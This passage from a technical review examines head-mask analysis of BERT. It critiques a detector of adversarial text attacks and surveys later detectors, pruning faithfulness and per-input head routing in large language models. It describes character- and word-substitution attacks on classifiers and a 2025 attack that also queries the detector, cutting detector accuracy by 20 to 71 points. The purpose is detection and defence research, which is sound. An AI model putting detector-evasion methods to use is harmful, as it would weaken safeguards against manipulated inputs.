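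The thesis doesn't compare these heads' attention to the altered words with their attention to the original words. This matters because many attacks target the words that most affect the prediction. In a film review, those are often sentiment words, which many heads may have attended to anyway.

Tokenisation could also inflate the new category. A misspelled word is often missing from BERT's vocabulary and is then split into several pieces. In "a sometimes tedious film.", 13 of the 49 possible token pairs (27%) involve "tedious". If a misspelling splits that word into three pieces, the text grows from seven tokens to nine, and 45 of the 81 pairs (56%) involve at least one of those pieces. A head that spread its attention at random would then often count as an altered-word head.

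Later evidence suggests that attention is a poor way to find replaced words. In *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, Tuck and Verma (2025) ranked the words in adversarial texts by the attention they received and, separately, by the size of the model's gradient at each word. When attacks replaced words, the gradient ranking placed the altered words near the top much more reliably than the attention ranking did. Attention did comparatively well on character-level attacks, which would fit the effect of splitting. However, they averaged attention over all heads in each layer and used RoBERTa and DeBERTa, so single heads in BERT may still focus on altered words.

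None of this links the altered-word heads to the masks. Biju does not report whether these heads' gates rise or fall on adversarial inputs, or whether removing the heads restores the correct class.

Biju also analyses the detector, AdvNet, with Grad-CAM, a technique from image recognition that uses gradients to find the inputs that most affect a network's output. Biju calls the heads whose gates have the most effect "refereeing heads". Word replacements involve more refereeing heads than character-level changes do. Biju's explanation is that a misspelled word looks unknown to BERT, so a small deviation from the usual gates is enough to mislead the model, whereas a synonym requires a larger one.

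Refereeing heads show which gates AdvNet uses, but BERT may not have relied on those heads when it made the error. If two heads' gates always rise and fall together, AdvNet may use only one of them. The explanation also treats the gates as part of the attack, but Biju fits them only after the model has made its prediction. This explanation is the basis for the thesis's prediction that character-level attacks are harder to detect. In the 2022 paper, the scores average about 83% for character-level attacks and 82% for word-level ones, so character-level attacks no longer appear harder to detect.

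### Attacks or errors?

The study covers only two of the four possible combinations of text and prediction:

| | Model is right | Model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered text | authentic inputs | not tested |
| Altered text | not tested | adversarial inputs |

A detector could score perfectly on this data without learning anything about attacks, by recognising only wrong predictions or only altered text. To tell these apart, researchers could run AdvNet on unaltered texts that the model misclassifies. The fine-tuned BERT that Zhu and colleagues use is right on 92.5% of AG News texts, which leaves about 570 errors among the 7,600 in the test set, enough for this test. If AdvNet flagged most of those, it would be an error detector, which could still be useful but would reveal little about how attacks work. Researchers could also run it on altered texts that the model still classifies correctly,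 to check whether it is detecting alteration.

A related possibility is that the gates mainly reflect the model's confidence. Attacks often push a text just across the boundary between two classes. In three examples from Zhu and colleagues, the model's confidence is 0.97 to 0.99 on the original texts and 0.54 to 0.72 on the altered ones. Less confident predictions produce larger gradients, so with plain gradient descent the gates would spread further apart on the altered texts.

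Neither the thesis nor the paper includes the obvious baseline, a detector that uses only the full model's confidence. If it flagged 80% of adversarial inputs and 14% of authentic ones, it would be right 83% of the time, about as often as AdvNet is on SST-2 when it uses all the gates. Biju mentions that some altered texts fooled the model with high confidence, so a detector based on confidence alone would miss some adversarial inputs.

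AdvNet could also use other shortcuts. The flip features include the target class. If an attack succeeds more often on positive reviews, most adversarial inputs will have "negative" as their target class, and AdvNet can gain accuracy from that imbalance. The real-valued gates would also let it do this, since they cluster by target class. Several attacks may also have altered the same original text, and neither work reports whether all versions of a text went into the same part of the 70-10-20 split. If they didn't, AdvNet may have trained on near-copies of its test inputs.

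The detector is also less practical than its accuracy on balanced test data suggests. Suppose one text in a hundred is adversarial and AdvNet correctly classifies 90.7% of adversarial texts and 90.7% of normal ones. Among 10,000 texts, it would correctly flag about 91 and wrongly flag about 920, so about nine in ten flagged texts would be normal.

### Detection since 2022

More recent detectors reach high accuracy without head masks. Zhu and colleagues' detector uses ELECTRA, a language model trained to spot words that another model has replaced, to find the five most suspicious tokens in a text. The detector then hides those tokens and measures how much the classifier's confidence in its original prediction changes. A large change suggests an attack. The method needs neither adversarial training data nor access to the classifier's internals.

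It reached AUCs between 0.965 and 0.989 against four word-level attacks on BERT, using AG News, IMDb and Yelp. It took 35.3 seconds to process 2,444 texts, about four times as long as running the classifier alone. AdvNet needs the equivalent of more than 20 predictions per text just to fit the gates. The accuracies aren't directly comparable, because AdvNet's test data also include character-level changes, deletions and reorderings.

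Zhu and colleagues also reran RDE, a 2022 detector that checks whether a text's internal vectors are unusual for the model. Its AUCs ranged from 0.944 to 0.980. Like AdvNet, RDE uses the model's internal state, but it doesn't have to fit anything to each input. The internal signs of an attack, or of an error, are therefore not specific to head masks.

Tuck and Verma hide important words one at a time and measure how far the model's representation of the text moves. On average, it moved 1.89 times as far for adversarial inputs as for unaltered ones, and hiding random words gave almost the same ratio. Adversarial inputs therefore seem less stable under many kinds of disturbance, which supports the general idea behind flipping heads but not the choice of which heads to flip. Their detector's accuracy ranged from 75.5% to 96.8%, but it had trouble with some unseen attacks. Its F1 score was only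 0.65 when it was trained on character-level changes and tested on one type of word replacement. Like Biju and colleagues, they left out altered texts that failed to fool the model, so their results may also partly reflect the model's errors rather than the attacks.

These results all assume that the attacker targets only the classifier. Rusert (2025), in *RedHerring Attack*, found that when an attacker could also query the detector, the accuracy of three other detectors fell by an average of 20 to 71 points, depending on the dataset. AdvNet isn't among the detectors that Rusert, Zhu and colleagues, or Tuck and Verma tested. No one appears to have independently reproduced AdvNet's results or published a test of it against attackers who know that it uses head masks.

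## Does the full model rely on the heads that are kept?

Biju's procedure guarantees that the subnetwork predicts the target class, but not that it does so in the same way as the full model. Switching off more than 100 heads changes what the remaining ones receive, so they may start doing something they never did in the full model. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) showed in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* that this can happen in image networks. One of the methods they examined, Distillation Guided Routing, resembles Biju's.

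### Neurons that become active only after pruning

Many image networks use ReLU neurons, which output zero when their weighted input is negative. For any one image, many of these neurons are therefore inactive and contribute nothing to the prediction. But removing other neurons can make an inactive neuron's input positive.

A small invented network shows the problem. Two neurons in the first layer, A and B, both output 1. They feed two neurons in the second layer:

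$$C=\mathrm{ReLU}(2A),\qquad D=\mathrm{ReLU}(2B-3A)$$

The network's output is $C+D$.

| Neurons switched on | C | D | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| all four | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| A and C | 2 | off | 2 |
| B and D | off | 2 | 2 |

B and D reproduce the output exactly, but in the full network D is inactive and removing B changes nothing. A search that only checks the output can't distinguish this pair from A and C, which produce the output in the full network.

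To show how far this can go, Khakzar and colleagues built a deliberately bad pruning algorithm. It gives each neuron a score that estimates how much the output would change without it:

$$s=\left|a\,\frac{\partial\Phi}{\partial a}\right|$$

Here $a$ is the neuron's activation and $\Phi$ is the network's response. Ordinary pruning would first remove the inactive neurons, which all score zero. The bad algorithm keeps them and removes the active neurons with the lowest scores, then recalculates all the scores and repeats. As it removes active neurons, some of the inactive ones become active and replace them.

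The algorithm removed neurons from VGG-16, using 1,000 ImageNet images, until 10% were left. About 69% of these had been inactive in the full network. Because the algorithm was built to find such neurons, the result shows that a search based on output alone can keep mostly inactive neurons, but not that ordinary methods do.

For Distillation Guided Routing with all gates starting at 1, which leaves the full network intact, the share was about 8%. When the gates started at random values between 0 and 1, the selected neurons differed more from those active in the full network, probably because the search then started from a network that already behaved differently from the full one. Khakzar and colleagues suggest that Wang and colleagues found meaningful subnetworks because they started the gates at 1.

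They instead select neurons by contribution, calculating the score $s$ once in the full network and keeping the neurons with the highest scores. The bad algorithm uses the same formula but keeps recalculating the score as the network shrinks. A slower version of their method averages the gradient over 50 steps while scaling the activations up from zero. Inactive neurons score zero in both versions, so neither can select them.

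Khakzar and colleagues tested whether the selected neurons matter by using them to rank the pixels of an image by importance, deleting the top-ranked pixels and retraining the network on what was left. If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall sharply. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the area under the accuracy curve was 0.574, compared with 0.741 when they applied the same gradient technique directly to the pixels (lower is better). The test did not include subnetworks found by pruning. The researchers also held the unselected neurons at their original values instead of setting them to zero, so the test doesn't show that the selected neurons are enough on their own.

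### How the objection applies to heads

Unlike an inactive neuron, an attention head almost never outputs zero, because its output is a weighted average of value vectors. But a head can still contribute very little, as many of those that attend to the end marker probably do.

A kept head may behave differently when earlier heads are missing. Suppose that heads in layers 3 and 4 normally carry the sentiment of "tedious" to the start marker, and that a head in layer 8 attends mostly to the end marker. Removing the earlier heads changes the vectors that reach layer 8, which changes the queries and keys that determine where the layer 8 head attends. That head might now attend to "tedious" and carry the sentiment itself. The mask would then keep a head that did almost nothing in the full model.

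A head can gain influence when others are turned off, even if its own output stays the same. After each attention block, BERT rescales every token's vector to a standard size (layer normalisation). If nine of a layer's 12 heads are off, the other three may make up a larger share of the rescaled vector. Turning heads off can also change the inputs to heads in every layer except the first, whose heads receive the token vectors before any head has acted.

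Biju's starting value adds to the concern, because gates of 0.5 halve every head's output before the fit begins. This is milder than starting at random values, since all heads keep their relative strengths. Starting near 1 would be closer to the full model, but the gates would then hardly move in ten steps of plain gradient descent. At $p=0.7$, where the gate is 0.994, Biju's gate function is about 34 times flatter than at $p=0.5$.

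The final cutoff makes the network differ much more from the full model than the starting value does, because it switches off most of the heads completely.

Selection by contribution can easily be applied to heads. If a gate multiplies a head's output, the derivative of the response with respect to the gate, at a gate value of 1, is the head's output times the gradient of the response with respect to that output. This score is therefore Michel's importance score for a single input, with the response in place of the loss. Computing it takes one forward and one backward pass, while Biju's fit takes ten of each.

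Researchers could add heads in order of this score until the model predicts the target class. Every head added early would have a measurable influence in the full model. But the score measures the effect of one gate at a time, so it can miss redundant heads. The kept heads could also behave differently once the rest are turned off.

### Comparing each head with itself

Researchers can measure directly how much the retained heads change. Let $O_h^{\text{full}}$ be what head $h$ adds to its layer's output in the full model, with one vector per token, and let $O_h^{\text{sub}}$ be what it adds in the subnetwork. The relative change is

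$$d_h=\frac{\lVert O_h^{\text{sub}}-O_h^{\text{full}}\rVert}{\lVert O_h^{\text{full}}\rVert}$$

A value of 0 means that the head's output is the same in both networks, and a value of 1 means that the change is as large as the head's original output. The check takes two forward passes per input, one through each network. Removing most of the heads will disturb the rest whichever ones are removed, so the values need a baseline. Random masks that keep the same number of heads in each layer would provide one.

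A large change in a retained head's output may be harmless if later layers don't use it. A stricter check is to run the subnetwork but replace each retained head's output with its output from the full model, leaving the other heads at zero. If the model still predicts the target class, those full-model outputs are enough for the prediction. If the prediction changes, the subnetwork probably depended on behaviour that appeared only after pruning.

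In the four-neuron example, this test separates the two pairs. A and C still give 2, but B and D give 0 instead of 2, because D's output in the full network is 0. In BERT the separation would be less clear, because the missing heads would still change the feed-forward networks' outputs.

### Many subnetworks in one model

Several different masks could pass this check for the same input. In Biju's experiments, flipping the mask in the middle four layers left the prediction unchanged on most authentic inputs. Each of these inputs therefore has at least two sufficient sets that share no heads in those layers.

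Dataset-level pruning is also unstable. In *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) fine-tuned BERT-Base five times on each of nine language tasks, changing only the random starting weights of the classification layer. They then removed heads and feed-forward networks from each model, least important first, as long as the model kept at least 90% of its performance.

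The set of surviving heads was only weakly consistent across the five models for a task. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.15 to 0.32. Prasanna and colleagues' explanation is that most heads have low importance scores at any stage, so removing one low-scoring head does about as little harm as removing another.

They also retrained randomly chosen subnetworks of the same size, and on most tasks these performed about as well as the selected ones. As a control, they replaced BERT's pre-trained weights with random ones, pruned the network at random and trained it. It still reached 78% accuracy on SST-2, where always guessing the more common class gives 51%. High accuracy after retraining is therefore weak evidence that the surviving heads were special.

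Choenni, Garrette and Shutova (2022), in *Data-Efficient Cross-Lingual Transfer with Language-Specific Subnetworks*, found the same instability when they chose heads for each language in a multilingual BERT. They repeated the pruning with four random seeds and kept every head that survived in at least one run. Stricter rules, such as keeping only the heads that survived in all four, gave worse results.

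The five models that Prasanna and colleagues pruned had different weights, so they may have relied on different heads. Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, avoided this problem by pruning a single BERT model 12 times. They trained the model on MNLI, froze its weights and fitted gates to match its predictions, changing only the random seed between pruning runs.

With half of the components removed, all 12 subnetworks stayed within about 3 points of the full model on MNLI. But they differed more on HANS, a test of sentence pairs that share many words although the first sentence doesn't imply the second. For example, "If the artist slept, the actor ran" doesn't imply that the actor ran. On such pairs, the subnetworks' accuracy ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%, while the full model scored 33.0%. So subnetworks that nearly match the full model on ordinary inputs may still handle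 unusual ones very differently.

The differences were even more extreme in a smaller model. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) trained a Transformer with 48 heads to turn statements into questions. All of its training examples fitted two rules. One moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves the auxiliary of the main clause. For a sentence like "The dog that can't swim can run", only the main-clause rule gives the correct question, "Can the dog that can't swim run?"

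Partway through training, the model followed the main-clause rule on 30% of such sentences. Ahuja and colleagues froze its weights and fitted separate sets of gates to its heads, each with a different goal. One resulting subnetwork followed the main-clause rule every time. Another never did, but was fully accurate on sentences like those in the training data. The same frozen weights therefore contained a subnetwork for each rule, and neither behaved like the full model.

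Ahuja and colleagues checked whether a flexible enough search can find any behaviour in any network. They applied the same pruning to networks with random weights, and it failed. It also failed to find the first-auxiliary rule in a model whose training data included examples that contradicted that rule, even after they tried 128 combinations of pruning settings. The pruning could therefore find only rules that the model had learned.

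This reassurance applies less to masks for single inputs. Each of these searches had to find heads that followed a rule across many sentences, while Biju's only has to find heads that produce one class for one text. To test how hard that is, researchers could also search for a binary mask that makes the model predict the other class. The more reviews for which they found one of similar size, the weaker the evidence a sufficient set would give about how the full model made its prediction.

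Masks from a single run can't reveal this ambiguity. Repeating the run on the same text should give the same mask, because Biju's fit involves no randomness. Slightly varying the starting gates or changing the learning rate would show which heads recur and which depend on the settings.

Recurring heads seem informative. Bhaskar and colleagues found nine heads that appeared in all their subnetworks, including 12 additional subnetworks that kept only 30% of the components. Twelve random subnetworks of this smaller size would be expected to share fewer than 0.0001 heads. Four of the nine heads attend to words that occur in both sentences. The researchers call the nine heads the "heuristic core" because they seem to extract simple features such as word overlap.

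### What happens when the recurring heads are removed

Bhaskar and colleagues removed the core heads from the full model to test whether it uses them. The table shows accuracy in percent on MNLI and on HANS pairs in which the second sentence swaps the subject and object of the first, such as "The doctor advised the president" and "The president advised the doctor". Layers and heads are numbered from 0.

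| Heads removed from the full model | MNLI | Swapped subject and object |
|---|---|---|
| none | 83.3 | 86.7 |
| layer 2, head 5 | 83.4 | 70.3 |
| layer 3, head 7 | 83.5 | 68.6 |
| layer 4, head 0 | 82.9 | 45.4 |
| all three | 80.4 | 3.6 |

On the swapped pairs, the model clearly relies on these heads. Removing a head outside the core lowers accuracy by only 0.5 points on average. On MNLI, removing each of the three heads on its own produces accuracy drops that sum to 0.1 points, but removing all three together lowers it by 2.9 points.

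Redundancy could explain this pattern, for example if two heads carry the same information. So could compensation, where the other heads and the feed-forward networks respond to the changed vectors and partly make up for the loss. Compensation can happen within a single forward pass, without retraining.

Feed-forward networks can also make a set of heads look more self-sufficient than it is. When Prasanna and colleagues pruned only heads, about 22% of them survived. When they also pruned feed-forward networks, about 75% of those networks survived, but the model needed 49% of its heads. Biju leaves every feed-forward network on, so the masks may be small partly because of how much those networks can compute.

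The 22% figure also bears on how specific Biju's masks are to each input. It amounts to about 32 heads, which is within the typical range of Biju's masks, but Prasanna and colleagues used the same heads for every input and didn't retrain the model. A fixed set of this size may therefore be enough for many inputs. However, they chose the heads using the same data on which they measured performance, and a model that keeps 90% of its performance may not keep 90% of its predictions.

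To test a mask as a whole, researchers could remove all its retained heads from the full model and compare the result with removing the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers. If removing the retained heads changes the prediction much more often, the full model probably relies on them. If it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may normally use these heads but have others that can take over.

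### Zeros or averages

These results also depend on what replaces a missing head. Biju and Ahuja and colleagues used zeros, while Bhaskar and colleagues used each head's average output over the training data. A toy sentiment model with two heads shows how the choice can change the answer. Its score is

$$K+S-2$$

and it predicts "positive" if the score is above zero. Head K contributes 2 to every review. Head S contributes 1 to positive reviews and −1 to negative ones. If three quarters of the reviews are positive, S's average contribution is 0.5. The table shows what happens when one head is removed on a positive review, which normally scores 1.

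| Head removed | Replaced with zero | Replaced with its average |
|---|---|---|
| K | −1, negative | 1, positive |
| S | 0, negative | 0.5, positive |

Both heads look necessary when we replace them with zeros, although K is the same for every review and so carries no information about this one. If we use each head's average instead, neither looks necessary, although only S can distinguish positive from negative reviews. S looks unnecessary because most of the reviews are positive, so its average pushes the score towards positive. If the reviews were evenly split between positive and negative, S's average would be 0, and replacing S with it would flip the prediction.

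Average outputs are usually better for finding which heads carry information about a particular text, because they preserve constant contributions like K's. But the averages should come from data with balanced classes, and researchers should check which class the model predicts when every head is set to its average.

The finding that one model contains several working subnetworks doesn't depend on whether averages or zeros are used, since Bhaskar and colleagues found it with averages and Ahuja and colleagues with zeros. The size and content of individual masks could still change considerably. Running Biju's binary masks with averages in place of zeros would show how many remain sufficient.

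### Matching every layer

A subnetwork is less likely to compute the prediction in a new way if its intermediate results must also match the full model's. *SPADE* (Soltani Moakhar, Iofinova and colleagues, 2023) takes this approach for image classifiers. For each image, it removes individual connections between neurons, then applies existing explanation techniques to the pruned network.

SPADE starts by making many altered copies of the image, for example by cropping it and changing its colours. It runs them through the full network and records the inputs $X_i$ and outputs $Y_i$ of each layer $i$. It then looks for new weights $\tilde W_i$, most of them zero, that reproduce the layer's recorded outputs from its recorded inputs:

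$$\min_{\tilde W_i}\ \lVert \tilde W_iX_i-Y_i\rVert_2^2$$

A limit on the number of non-zero weights in each layer determines how much SPADE removes. In the last layers of ResNet-50, the image network studied most in the SPADE paper, it can remove more than 95% of the connections.

This objective addresses much of the concern about inactive neurons, because if a neuron's weighted input is clearly negative in the full network, making it positive would add a large error. The objective also doesn't refer to any class, so it avoids the label leakage that affects Biju's fit. But small errors can still build up from layer to layer, because SPADE prunes each layer separately, using inputs from the full network.

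Soltani Moakhar and colleagues first tested whether SPADE improves saliency maps, which score each pixel by its influence on the prediction. Because nobody normally knows which pixels a network used, they trained ResNet-50 to predict a particular wrong class whenever an image contained a certain emoji. The emoji was then almost certainly responsible for that prediction, and they measured how well the maps ranked its pixels above the rest.

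The average AUC across ten saliency-map methods rose from 91.0% to 96.6%. The gains ranged from 0.3 points for a method that already scored 98.0% to 9.7 points for the weakest.

In a control experiment, they pruned the network using a different image from the one they wanted to explain. The table gives the average AUC over 100 images, in percent.

| Image used for pruning | AUC |
|---|---|
| none (full network) | 90.1 |
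| the image itself | 95.6 |
| another image with the same emoji | 69.7 |
| another image from the same class | 58.3 |
| a random image | 59.3 |

Pruning for the wrong image makes the maps much worse than not pruning at all. The connections SPADE keeps therefore depend on the particular image, not just on its class or on what the network needs in general.

Two further tests used networks without implanted emojis and checked the results against the full network. In one, the researchers added pixels to a blank image in order of importance and measured how quickly the full network became confident in its prediction. A faster version of SPADE raised the average score from 44.2% to 47.2%, and eight of the ten methods improved. LIME's score, the highest without pruning, fell from 73.2% to 65.4%.

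The other test involved 24 volunteers and images that ResNet-50 had misclassified. The volunteers saw an artificial picture generated to activate the output neuron for one class, and were asked which of two regions in the real image activated that neuron. They picked the expected region 69.8% of the time with SPADE and 56.7% without it. Part of this gain came from fewer undecided answers. When they did choose a region, the rates were 79.9% with SPADE and 73.6% without it. The expected regions came from another saliency method applied to the full network, so the study measures agreement between two explanations rather than whether either is correct.

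SPADE is good evidence that pruning for one input can help explain the full network, at least for images. But better saliency maps don't establish that the network relies on every connection that remains. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues also say they didn't design SPADE to trace how a concept activates a neuron. The amount of pruning in each layer needs tuning too, and they tuned it mainly with implanted emojis.

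In their only test on BERT, they pruned just the classification layer, not the attention heads, and measured how well the resulting saliency maps identified important words in SST-2 and AG News. Three of the four scores improved slightly and one got worse.

SPADE's objective would be easy to apply to attention heads, because a layer's attention output is a sum with one term per head. Let $O_i$ be what head $i$ adds in the full model. Switching off a set $R$ of heads in that layer causes the error

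$$\Bigl\lVert\sum_{i\in R}O_i\Bigr\rVert^2=\sum_{i\in R}\sum_{k\in R}\langle O_i,O_k\rangle$$

where $\langle O_i,O_k\rangle$ is the dot product of the two heads' contributions, taken over all tokens. Each layer of BERT-Base has only $2^{12}=4{,}096$ possible sets, so a computer could try them all. For all 12 layers, that makes 49,152 sets. The search would need no gradients and no target class, although researchers would still have to check that the combined mask preserves the prediction.

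This version's error would count every token equally, even though only the start marker's vector affects the prediction in the last layer. The error would also be small when the removed heads cancel each other out. For example, if two heads contribute 2 and −1.9 along the same direction, removing both causes an error of only 0.01. Removing a third head that contributes 0.5 causes an error of 0.25, so the search would keep this head and drop the two stronger ones.

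## What happens when a network learns to choose its heads for each input?

A trained selector, or router, is a small extra network that switches heads on or off before they run, based on the input or the model's state partway through. Biju's method instead starts with the model's prediction and searches for heads that reproduce it.

A selector doesn't receive the predicted class, so the class can't set the direction of every gate as it does in Biju's fit. But the selector can still infer the class from its input. A news item that contains the word "goalkeeper" is almost certainly about sports, and by the later layers the model's vectors may contain most of the information needed to predict the class.

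Fitting one of Biju's masks takes about as much computation as 20 predictions, while a selector adds a few percent to the computation for one prediction. Researchers build selectors mainly to save computation, so their experiments measure speed and accuracy. These results can show that a model can do without certain heads, but not why the selector kept the others.

### One selector per layer

In *Deja Vu*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) built selectors for OPT, a family of language models with up to 175 billion parameters. OPT models generate text one token at a time, so the selectors choose heads for each new token rather than once for the whole text. Liu and colleagues use "contextual sparsity" to mean small, input-dependent sets of heads and feed-forward neurons that give nearly the same output as the full model.

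They first checked that such sets exist. They ran the full model on an input and recorded which heads had long output vectors, then ran it again with only those heads. The predictions stayed similar with up to 80% of the heads off for a given token, and different examples used different heads. This check saves no time because the first run uses every head, so they trained selectors to predict which heads to keep.

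The selector for a layer takes the current token's vector $y$, which has 12,288 numbers in OPT-175B. Two fully connected layers turn it into one score per head, and the heads that the selector predicts to be active then run. To obtain training labels, Liu and colleagues ran the full model on 500 random texts from C4, a large collection of web pages. Head $i$ gets the label $\ell_i=1$ for a token if its output length reaches a threshold $t$, and 0 otherwise. Their published algorithm leaves the loss function open. The usual choice for yes/no labels is binary cross-entropy, where $q_i$ is the selector's probability that head $i$ is active:

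$$-\sum_i\bigl[\ell_i\log q_i+(1-\ell_i)\log(1-q_i)\bigr]$$

Suppose four heads have output lengths of 3.1, 0.2, 1.4 and 0.1, and $t$ is 1, so their labels are 1, 0, 1 and 0. If the selector gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1, the loss is 1.35, and the third head accounts for 0.92 of it. The selector would probably skip that head even though its output is longer than $t$, so training raises the head's score.

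If the model had to wait for a selector, the delay would cancel the time the selector saves. Liu and colleagues therefore give each selector the token's vector from one layer earlier, so it can run while the model is still computing that earlier layer. This works because the vectors change little from one layer to the next. In OPT-175B, the cosine similarity between vectors at consecutive layers is around 0.99 from the second layer on, where 1 means the same direction.

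When a model generates text, a head that the selector skips at one token may run at a later one, and it then needs its keys and values for the earlier token. Liu and colleagues store the earlier token's vector so that the model can compute these keys and values later. A head that is "off" at a token therefore adds nothing there, but later tokens can still use the head to read that token.

With half its attention heads off and all its feed-forward neurons on, OPT-175B stayed within about 1.1 points of its normal accuracy on each of seven tasks. When Liu and colleagues also switched off feed-forward neurons, for a total sparsity of about 75%, the model generated text 1.8 to 2 times as fast as with an optimised Nvidia library. When they chose heads and neurons based on the token's original embedding, which contains nothing about the surrounding text, accuracy fell even at 50% sparsity, so the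 best choice depends on context as well as the current token.

These selectors don't change the model's weights. They also remove the heads that add least to each layer, so the remaining heads should receive nearly the same inputs as in the full model. A retained head is therefore less likely to take on a new role, which is a serious concern with Biju's masks. But small contributions can add up. If 80 skipped heads each contribute a vector of length 0.1, their sum has a length of about 0.9 when the directions are random and 8 when they all point the same way.

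The length of a head's output vector is also an imperfect measure of how much the prediction depends on that head, because a long output may be the same for every text and a short one may still matter to later layers. The speed and accuracy results show that OPT can do without many heads at a given token, but they don't show that the remaining heads determined the next word.

### Later selectors for language models

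*ShadowLLM* (Akhauri, AbouElhamayed and colleagues, 2024) replaces output length with a measure of influence, essentially Michel's importance score for a single input. It also replaces the separate selectors with one that uses the first layer's attention output to set the mask for all later layers.

They compared four versions of OPT-13B on seven tasks. The three masked versions switch off half of the heads and neurons:

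| Version | Average accuracy (%) | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 58.32 | 2,609 |
| Same mask for every input | 55.34 | 2,014 |
| Selectors in the style of *Deja Vu* | 59.28 | 2,981 |
| ShadowLLM | 61.19 | 2,562 |

The third version is their own reimplementation, and its overhead makes it slower than the full model. For interpretation, the accuracy column matters more. ShadowLLM beats the full model by almost three points, probably because its selector trained on 2,720 examples from the same seven tasks, using scores that depend on the correct answers. The higher accuracy is useful in practice, but a mask that corrects the full model's mistakes doesn't show how the model makes them.

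In *Polar Sparsity*, Shrestha, Settlemyer and colleagues (2025) went back to choosing heads by output length and adapted the idea to servers that process many texts at once. Different texts need different feed-forward neurons, so a large batch needs most of them. Attention runs separately for each text, so each text can keep its own heads however large the batch is. A single-layer selector scores the heads, and the model runs the $k$ highest-scoring ones in every layer except the first, which always runs in full. The method made generation up to 2.2 times as fast.

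| Model | Heads that run | Full model (%) | With selector (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 50% | 53.1 | 52.4 |
| OPT-66B | 30% | 57.0 | 56.0 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 50% | 60.8 | 59.4 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 50% | 64.7 | 63.3 |
| LLaMA-3.1 70B | 62.5% of groups | 72.4 | 71.2 |

The OPT models also skip feed-forward neurons. Shrestha and colleagues describe the accuracy as within 1% of the full model, but the three LLaMA models lose 1.2 to 1.4 points on average. Losses on a few tasks are much larger. LLaMA-2 7B drops from 41.8% to 35.6% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 62.8% to 55.2% on RTE. On the other seven tasks it changes by at most two points.

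Shrestha and colleagues conclude that harder tasks need more heads, but their selector keeps the same number of heads, $k$, for every input. Its masks can therefore show which heads have long outputs on a given text, but the number of heads kept can't be used to measure how difficult the text is.

The 70B model needs a larger share of its heads partly because it uses grouped-query attention, as many newer language models do. In this design, several heads share one set of keys and values. The selector has to keep or drop each group as a whole, so it may drop an important head along with unimportant ones. *DART-ing Through the Drift* (2026) adds that shared keys make the heads in a group work in a common subspace, which leaves fewer of them inactive. The 80% figure from OPT may therefore be too optimistic for newer models.

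### Does the choice have to depend on the input?

A selector may pick different heads for different texts even if one fixed set would work just as well. But in the ShadowLLM comparison, the fixed mask scored four to six points below the input-dependent ones, which is good evidence for choosing per input. Akhauri and colleagues also ranked the heads of OPT-1.3B by importance on 5,000 inputs. The ranks varied most in the early and late layers, so a fixed choice may be adequate in the middle layers.

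Other results favour fixed sets. *VisHead-Spec* (2026) studies a small model that drafts text about images for a larger model to check. In that setup, a learned router that decided at each token whether certain heads should read the image did no better than letting those heads read it at every token. *RedKnot* (2026) summarises earlier findings that whether a head reads the whole text or mostly recent tokens is largely a fixed property of the head.

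These findings are compatible if heads have stable roles that are useful only on some inputs, such as handling negation. But some heads seem to be needed for many inputs. When Liu and colleagues processed several texts together, the number of heads needed for at least one text grew more slowly than the number of texts.

A selector can also reduce a head's computation without switching it off. The survey *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes Elastic Attention, a 2026 method that selects for each input which heads attend to the full text and which attend to only part of it. Its selections would show which heads need distant information, a narrower question than which heads the model needs at all.

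### Training the network together with its selector

All the selectors for OPT and LLaMA above were added to already trained models. The heads and the selector can instead be trained together, so that the heads adapt to being chosen. *A Mixture of h-1 Heads is Better than h Heads* (2020) interprets ordinary attention as a mixture of "experts", each leaving out one head. In *Mixture of Attention Heads* (2022), a router picks a few attention experts for each token, and the experts tend to specialise in particular types of token.

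Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *MoH*, apply routing to the heads that a Transformer already has. Some heads are shared and run for every token. For the rest, the router multiplies the token's vector $x_t$ by a learned matrix and runs the $K$ heads with the highest scores. Each head's output then gets a weight:

$$g_i=\begin{cases}\alpha_1\,\mathrm{softmax}(W_sx_t)_i & \text{shared head}\\ \alpha_2\,\mathrm{softmax}(W_rx_t)_i & \text{selected head}\\ 0 & \text{any other head}\end{cases}$$

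The factors $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ also depend on the token and balance the two groups. Without a constraint, a router tends to send most tokens to a few heads, and the others learn little. To discourage this, Jin and colleagues add a penalty, $\sum_i P_if_i$, where $f_i$ is the share of tokens that select head $i$ and $P_i$ is its average router score. With two heads, the penalty is 1 if one head gets every token with a score of 1, and 0.5 if each gets half the tokens and an average score of 0.5. The choice of heads therefore partly reflects this penalty on uneven use.

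On ImageNet, Jin and colleagues' larger vision model scored 84.9% with 75% of its heads and 84.7% with half of them, against 84.8% for a standard model. In image generation, quality fell even with 75% of the heads. Their version of LLaMA3-8B averaged 64.0% with 75% of the heads, 2.4 points above the original. But it had trained on another 400 billion tokens, 300 billion of them before routing was introduced. On a slightly different set of benchmarks, the model scored 64.7% just before routing and 64.8% after it. Routing therefore preserved accuracy but probably contributed little of the gain.

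The choice of heads varies with the input's content. In the last routed layer, the heads are used in different proportions for images of desks, goldfish and ice cream, and the proportions also differ among three language tasks. The router isn't guided by class labels in that layer, so the differences come from its input. In the LLaMA version, though, 16 heads in each layer always run, and the router ranks the others by the length of their query vectors.

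The mask shows which heads the routed network uses at each token, but training with a router changes what the heads do, so the mask doesn't describe the original network. In the vision model, the average similarity between the heads' attention patterns was 0.40 with routing and 0.52 without it.

Faye, Mbaye and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Head Budgeting for Efficient Multi-Head Attention*, also let the number of heads vary. They trained their model, BudgetFormer, from scratch with four layers of eight heads. Each layer averages the vectors of all tokens and uses this average to predict a score for each head and a budget $s$ between 0 and 1. It then runs the $\max(1,\lfloor 8s\rfloor)$ heads with the highest scores. For example, a budget of 0.4 gives $8\times0.4=3.2$, so three heads run.

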